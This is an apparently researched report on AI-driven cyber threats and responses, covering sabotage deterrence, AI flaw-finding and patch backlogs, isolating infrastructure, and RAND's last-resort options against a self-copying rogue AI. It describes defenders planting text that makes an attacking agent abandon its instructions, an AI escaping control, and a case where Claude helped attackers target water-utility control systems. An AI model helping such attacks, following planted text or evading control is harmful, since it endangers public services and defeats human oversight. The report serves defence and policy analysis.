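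Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side dared to launch its nuclear weapons. Its proponents argue that a state building superintelligence to gain lasting dominance would endanger every country if it lost control of the system, and would have its rivals at its mercy if it kept control. The rivals therefore have reason to disable the project either way, and a government that expects this has little to gain from starting.

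The threatened actions grow more severe by stages:

1. spying on the project;
2. covert sabotage that quietly spoils its work;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants;
4. physical attacks on the same targets;
5. threats against things unrelated to AI, or wider war.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They argue that a government could not escape the threat by burying its data centres, because this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction. They describe this stand-off as already existing between the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they propose that each side should know what the others would do at each stage, build large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors confirm that ordinary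 AI services are not part of a bid for dominance.

The threat resembles the protective actions in MIRI's draft agreement but does not require a treaty, which makes it attractive for dealing with states that refuse to sign one.

### Applying the threat to a small isolated state

Sabotage can deter a government only if its rivals can find the project, disable it and are willing to try. If these chances are independent:

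chance of losing the project = chance of discovery × chance of disabling it × chance that rivals dare

Suppose the chances of the three steps are 90, 80 and 70 per cent for a great power's frontier project. Its government then faces about a 50 per cent chance of losing the project, which might be enough to deter it. For 16 chips in Pyongyang, the chances might be 10, 30 and 10 per cent, which gives a 0.3 per cent chance of losing them. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the threat weakens when every step is doubtful.

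Satellites can usually find a frontier AI project, but they would miss a cluster of 16 chips in an office. Even if spies found the cluster, they might not be able to tell whether it was running a university chatbot or an attack.

Isolating a small cluster makes it harder to hack, but Stuxnet still reached the isolated systems at Natanz. That operation took years, while an attacker using a downloaded model can be ready in days. The coalition could destroy the building with a missile if it knew where the cluster was, but a cluster of two servers is easy to move.

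North Korea has nuclear weapons, as well as artillery within range of Seoul. Its leaders could mistake an attack on a government computer centre for the start of an attempt to overthrow them. A coalition that was unwilling to risk war over a nuclear test site would be very unlikely to risk it over a few servers. A threat to attack would be more believable against a small state without nuclear weapons, but that state would also be easier to influence through its chip suppliers and internet transit providers.

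Destroying a frontier AI project before it finishes training could prevent the model from being created, but bombing one cluster would not affect copies of a published model stored elsewhere.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this, writing that deterrence requires rational actors and has little value if "rogue regimes or extremist factions" acquire large numbers of AI chips. They propose keeping chips and dangerous model weights away from such states by tracking shipments and stopping smugglers. This could prevent North Korea from assembling a frontier data centre, but probably not from running a published model on one or two servers.

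### Objections to mutual sabotage between great powers

Critics doubt that the threat would be stable even between the United States and China. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, argued in 2025 that rivals cannot see each other's progress clearly, that sabotage may only delay a project and that nobody has agreed on what would justify an attack. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold added that governments counting chips and data centres could miss a sudden improvement in methods. A government might then attack a harmless project, or notice a dangerous one too late.

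Hendrycks and colleagues address some of these worries in the 2025 paper. They expect the threat of sabotage to give governments leverage to demand inspections instead of relying on spies. They suggest that an AI system could eventually check a rival's code on site and report only whether the project had kept to its declared limits, without revealing secrets. They call this idea speculative. It would also require both governments to trust the same inspection software, which would be difficult for states preparing to sabotage each other.

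Another objection is that mutual sabotage requires a government to attack a rival that has not yet attacked anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence only threatens retaliation. International law offers little support for doing this by force, and the rival might see it as the first act of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that clearly announced stages of escalation would prevent such misunderstandings, and that covert sabotage causes little diplomatic damage. But these replies conflict, because covert sabotage works best when the target does not know who carried it out, which makes an announced threat less effective.

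The attacks on Gulf data centres support the paper's claim that such buildings are hard to defend, but give less support to the idea that the threat of attack deters anyone. Early in the war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites they planned to attack, and the United States kept fighting. According to CNN, the Gulf states are still committed to AI, though some insurers and investors have become more cautious. The comparison is loose, because Iran was trying to make the war more damaging rather than to stop a particular AI project.

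Later in 2025, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to their critics that deterrence was still the best option available. They may be right about a race between two great powers, where a voluntary halt would depend on trust that neither side has.

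## Limiting the damage when the source cannot be stopped

Deterrence has failed once an attack is under way. If the host state refuses every demand, or a worm is already running on hijacked machines in dozens of countries, the coalition has to limit the damage through its own machines, network operators and public services.

### The order of the work

Before an attack, computer owners can reduce the number of open targets by fixing known flaws, replacing default passwords and disconnecting machines that don't need the internet. Once an attack begins, they have to notice it, isolate the infected parts of their networks and then clean the machines. Isolation comes first because another infected machine can reinfect a clean one the same day. Meanwhile, hospitals, power companies and waterworks need some other way to keep operating.

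Early repairs make the later work easier. In the earlier growth model, infections doubled every day unless owners cleaned half of the infected machines daily. If owners had already fixed half of the targets, half of the worm's attempts would fail. Infections would then grow by 50 per cent a day, and cleaning a third of the infected machines daily would stop the growth. With 80 per cent of targets fixed, cleaning a sixth would be enough. The benefit would be smaller against an AI-driven worm, which can try other weaknesses.

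### Four layers of defence

The March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents groups defences into four layers, so that an attack has to get past several of them.

| Layer | Aim | Examples | Need for the host state's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Keep the most capable attack models from spreading | Guarding model weights, vetting users | None, unless its own companies develop such models |
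| Defend | Leave attackers fewer weaknesses | Finding and fixing flaws, staging test attacks | None |
| Detect | Notice hostile agents early | Decoy machines, shared warnings | Useful for activity on its own servers |
| Disrupt | Stop or weaken agents already at work | Closing accounts, blocking traffic, switching off chips | Essential for machines on its territory |

A developer can slow the spread of dangerous models by capping how much data leaves its data centre. The weights of a leading model can fill terabytes, so a cap could make stealing them take months instead of days. The developer can also offer low-risk capabilities to everyone, vet customers who want riskier ones, and reserve the most dangerous for chosen defenders. Neither measure helps once the weights are public.

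When attackers run a downloaded model, defenders have to look for indirect signs, such as unusual orders for computing power, or set up decoy machines that no honest user would visit. In one experiment, AI attackers directed about 90 per cent of their commands at decoys. But researchers have not found a signature that reliably distinguishes an AI agent from a human attacker, and there may not be one.

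Some ways to disrupt an attack do not require the host state's help. An internet provider in a victim's country can discard the attackers' commands or isolate an infected customer, and a cloud company can suspend an account. Defenders can also plant text that makes an attacking agent abandon its instructions. Finding text that works usually takes hundreds of attempts against the same system, and defenders are unlikely to get that many during an attack. But if investigators discover that the agent runs on an open-weight model, defenders can download the same model and test text on their own copy.

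The report presents these measures as examples, and many remain untested against agents this capable. Finding and fixing software flaws has by far the most evidence behind it.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected technology companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in the power, water and healthcare sectors (*Expanding Project Glasswing*).

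Anthropic also uses its models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It publishes a running count of what happens to these flaws (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
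| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, without the outside review.

A larger share of reported flaws is now being fixed, but the backlog has grown. In June, the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, or about 6 per cent. By November that share had doubled, while the number of reported flaws without a fix had risen from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of those flaws had been reported only days earlier. The count also leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners found and fixed in their own products.

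Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck takes a harsher view. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Another 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Anthropic's higher count of 629 fixes probably includes some whose details it has not yet published. Both counts are small compared with the number of flaws the models found.

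Checking the reports takes time too. The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but the share was lower for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen were not security flaws, and he had confirmed six as minor ones. This is only one project, but it shows how much checking a maintainer may have to do before writing any fix.

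Many projects have few people for this work. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a review of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, now gets about 70 security messages a month, up from about nine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

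Governments and companies have started to pay for more help with finding and fixing software flaws. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws and speed up repairs. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested fixes (TechTarget, *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*, 2026).

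AI can also write fixes for software flaws. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 86 per cent and fixed 68 per cent of the flaws that organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code. The average task took 45 minutes and cost $152. Maintainers still have to check that a fix doesn't break anything else, and users have to install it.

### Where the delay lies

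| Task | Time it took |
|---|---|
| Finding a flaw in the Firefox browser with Claude | 20 minutes |
| Writing a fix for a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found | Two weeks on average |
| Installing a critical fix at one of America's 500 largest companies | More than 40 days on average |
| Turning a disclosed flaw into a working exploit with Mythos Preview | Hours |

Gunnar Hellekson, a Red Hat executive quoted in TechTarget, estimated the 40-day figure in the table. The other figures come from Anthropic's work. The figures describe different flaws, so they can't be added up to give the life of any single one. But they show that faster discovery now saves little time. Halving the search for the Firefox flaw would save ten minutes, while halving the installation time would save about 20 days. In its *Glasswing initial update*, Anthropic identified the human work of checking, reporting and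 repairing flaws as the bottleneck.

Releasing a fix can increase the risk to anyone slow to install it, because attackers can study the new code to find the flaw in the old. According to the Atlantic Council, the AI model Mythos Preview built an exploit from a disclosed flaw for about $2,000. Verizon's 2024 survey of data breaches found that, even before such models, attackers started using newly disclosed flaws after an average of five days, while organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already using.

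Owners often have good reasons to delay installing a fix. They need to test whether it works with their other software and find a time to switch the machine off. A hospital can't simply shut down equipment that is keeping a patient alive. Some attacks also begin before any defender knows about the flaw, so the owner has no fix to install and must rely on detection and isolation alone.

### Who stays exposed

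Operators of power and water systems often have decades-old software and small security budgets. Duke Energy and other American power companies spent months asking for access to the strongest models. Infobae reports that Anthropic gave them Mythos in late summer 2026 and that they were still testing it in November.

In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion worth of credit for Daybreak, its cybersecurity service, to defenders such as water and power companies, local governments and small banks. They can use it to search old code, investigate suspicious activity, and write and test fixes. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026), the company wanted them to use the credit within six months. The amount measures how much AI they may use, but it is a poor guide to how many flaws they will fix, because a utility with two technicians could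 receive a long list of weaknesses and still have nobody to replace the equipment.

Operators in poorer countries wait longer for access. OpenAI started in the United States and planned to expand to partner countries. Anthropic's programme covers more than 15 countries, but the US government can restrict it. In June 2026 the government blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5, then let American operators of critical infrastructure use it again before others, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5*. A waterworks in a country outside these programmes may still benefit, because fixes to open-source software are free to everyone. But it needs someone to install them, and publishing a fix also helps attackers target owners who haven't installed it.

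Cheap devices such as the television boxes in the Kimwolf botnet are even harder to protect, because many will never get a fix. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require manufacturers to provide security updates for connected products they sell in the EU. That will not fix boxes already in people's homes, so internet providers may have to block the boxes' traffic or persuade customers to replace them.

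### Keeping essential services running

Some machines will be infected whatever their owners do, so the operators of essential services also plan to work without those machines. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, the largest fuel pipeline in the United States, shows what can happen without such plans. After attackers broke into the company's office computers, the company shut down 8,850 kilometres of pipeline as a precaution, which caused fuel shortages on the east coast for a week.

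Separating industrial equipment from the office network can keep a break-in on that network from reaching the equipment. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an attack on a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico by attackers using Claude and OpenAI's models. Once they were in the office network, Claude identified a gateway to the pumps and treatment systems as a valuable target without anyone pointing it out. The attackers tried to get through and failed, and the security company Dragos found no evidence that they had reached the control systems.

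The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) wants operators to be able to cut their vital control systems off from every other network for three months while still delivering essential services, and to rebuild those systems completely from tested backups kept offline. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, published detailed instructions with Australia and other partners in July.

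An operator starts by deciding what it must deliver and to whom, such as a certain number of megawatts for hospitals and military bases. It then finds every connection to the machines that do this work, including suppliers' remote access and shared clocks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) gives the example of an imaginary power company that isolates itself in five steps as the danger grows:

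1. It stops employees from reaching the control systems from home.
2. It stops remote access from its own offices.
3. It cuts all links between the office network and the control systems.
4. It cuts the less important links between separate control systems.
5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

The company would decide in advance what triggers each step and keep a paper copy of the plan. It would also test the isolation of all its vital systems together, because testing only one could miss something they all depend on.

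Isolation has its own dangers. Isolated machines stop receiving fixes, and outside experts can no longer monitor them for intruders. Staff have to bring in files on memory sticks, which could be infected, just as equipment brought into Natanz carried Stuxnet. People have to do work that computers used to do automatically. Some services cannot isolate themselves fully because they depend on the internet or have sites spread over a large area.

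Cost is another obstacle. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, welcomed the idea of isolation but doubted that many operators could afford it, according to ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure*. A government that wants a small waterworks to run in isolation for three months will probably have to pay for some of the preparation.

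### RAND's assessment of three last resorts

If an AI had copied itself around the world and threatened human survival, governments might consider measures that would be absurd against an ordinary botnet. Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three such measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre.

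A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits. At its strongest, the pulse could create 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and destroy the components attached to it. But each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

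Nobody knows how much equipment the pulse would destroy. A windowless building with metal walls weakens it to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be well shielded. The power grid would probably suffer more. People would then lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI, and the AI might restore itself from backups. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

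**Global internet shutdown.** Vermeer considered several ways to stop traffic everywhere, which is much harder than disconnecting one country. One is for the largest carriers to withdraw their route announcements, but the United States would need control of nearly all of them at once, and many are foreign. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

The domain name system would be easier to disable. Twelve organisations run the main servers at its root, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers store copies of its records, so most names would keep working for about a day. After that, people would struggle to find websites, but an AI could use numerical addresses instead.

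Governments could instead shut down the 10 to 20 largest internet exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables, which would probably disrupt most traffic. Some connections would remain, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links.

A shutdown would also stop payments, disrupt emergency services and prevent people from coordinating the clean-up online. The AI would still be on the infected machines when the connections came back.

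**Specialised AI.** Engineers might release what Vermeer calls "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the hostile AI needs. They might also build a "hunter/killer" AI that finds the hostile AI and deletes it. Either would need to break into computers as skilfully as its target, and the hunter would also have to stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements conflict, because restrictions that keep the hunter safe could also make it lose. For example, the hostile AI could exploit the hunter's off switch. The hunter would have one clear advantage, since its owners could give it whole data centres while the hostile AI had to steal computing power.

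Someone tried a simple version of this in 2003. The Welchia worm removed another worm, Blaster, from infected computers and installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw both worms used. But Welchia's traffic jammed many company and government networks.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI is the most likely of these options to work, though still highly speculative. He recommends that governments plan joint responses before a crisis, because coordinated local action could do less harm than anything one country could impose on the whole world. Attackers in a sanctuary would have far less dangerous AI than the one he imagined, so his assessment gives little reason to use any of the three options against them.

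### Whether AI favours attack or defence

IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders because organisations designed their repair routines for a slower pace. Defenders have to repair every important weakness without interrupting business, while an attacker needs only one that works. VulnCheck also warns that attackers could find and use many of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog before Anthropic reports them. By October 2026, Glasswing had been running for about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with the leading models on cyber tasks, so the restrictions on Mythos Preview gave defenders only a temporary lead.

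Defenders have advantages too. They can use the strongest models first, search their own private code and change the design of their networks. A single fix can protect every machine that installs it, and the attacker may lose the exploit as soon as the flaw is fixed. History gives defenders some support. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, though Sulmeyer expects AI to change the conditions that held them back.

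Some researchers at RAND are optimistic that practical safeguards could protect American infrastructure even from a superintelligence. The online essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* explains that success would be so important because the same safeguards would work against both an AI that nobody controls and one that obeys a hostile state. They would also make open-weight models much less dangerous. But nobody has built these defences yet, and unrepaired flaws already leave systems open to much weaker attackers.

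Counting the flaws that AI finds cannot settle the dispute, because the same discovery can help either side. A better measure is how long a machine stays open to attack:

days exposed = day the owner installs the fix − day attackers have a working exploit

On Verizon's survey figures, a typical critical flaw would leave a machine exposed for 55 − 5 = 50 days. If AI let attackers build the exploit in one day and owners were no faster, the exposure would rise to 54 days. If AI also helped owners install the fix within 20 days, the exposure would fall to 19 days. Researchers would need to track how quickly attackers exploit and owners fix the same flaws, and count the flaws that attackers used before any fix existed.

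It would also help to know how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If they rarely do, a defender can fix thousands of flaws and still leave attackers with most of their exploits. If the overlap is large, each fix is worth more, but each unfixed flaw in the backlog is also more useful to attackers. There are signs that the overlap is large. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May 2026 that different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

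Researchers could fill the gaps in these figures with realistic trials. They could give attackers and defenders equally capable models on a copy of a working company network, then measure how far the attackers got and how long essential services were down. They would need to repeat the trial with the staff and budget of a small waterworks, because a bank that installs fixes overnight and a utility that waits two months could get opposite results from the same AI.
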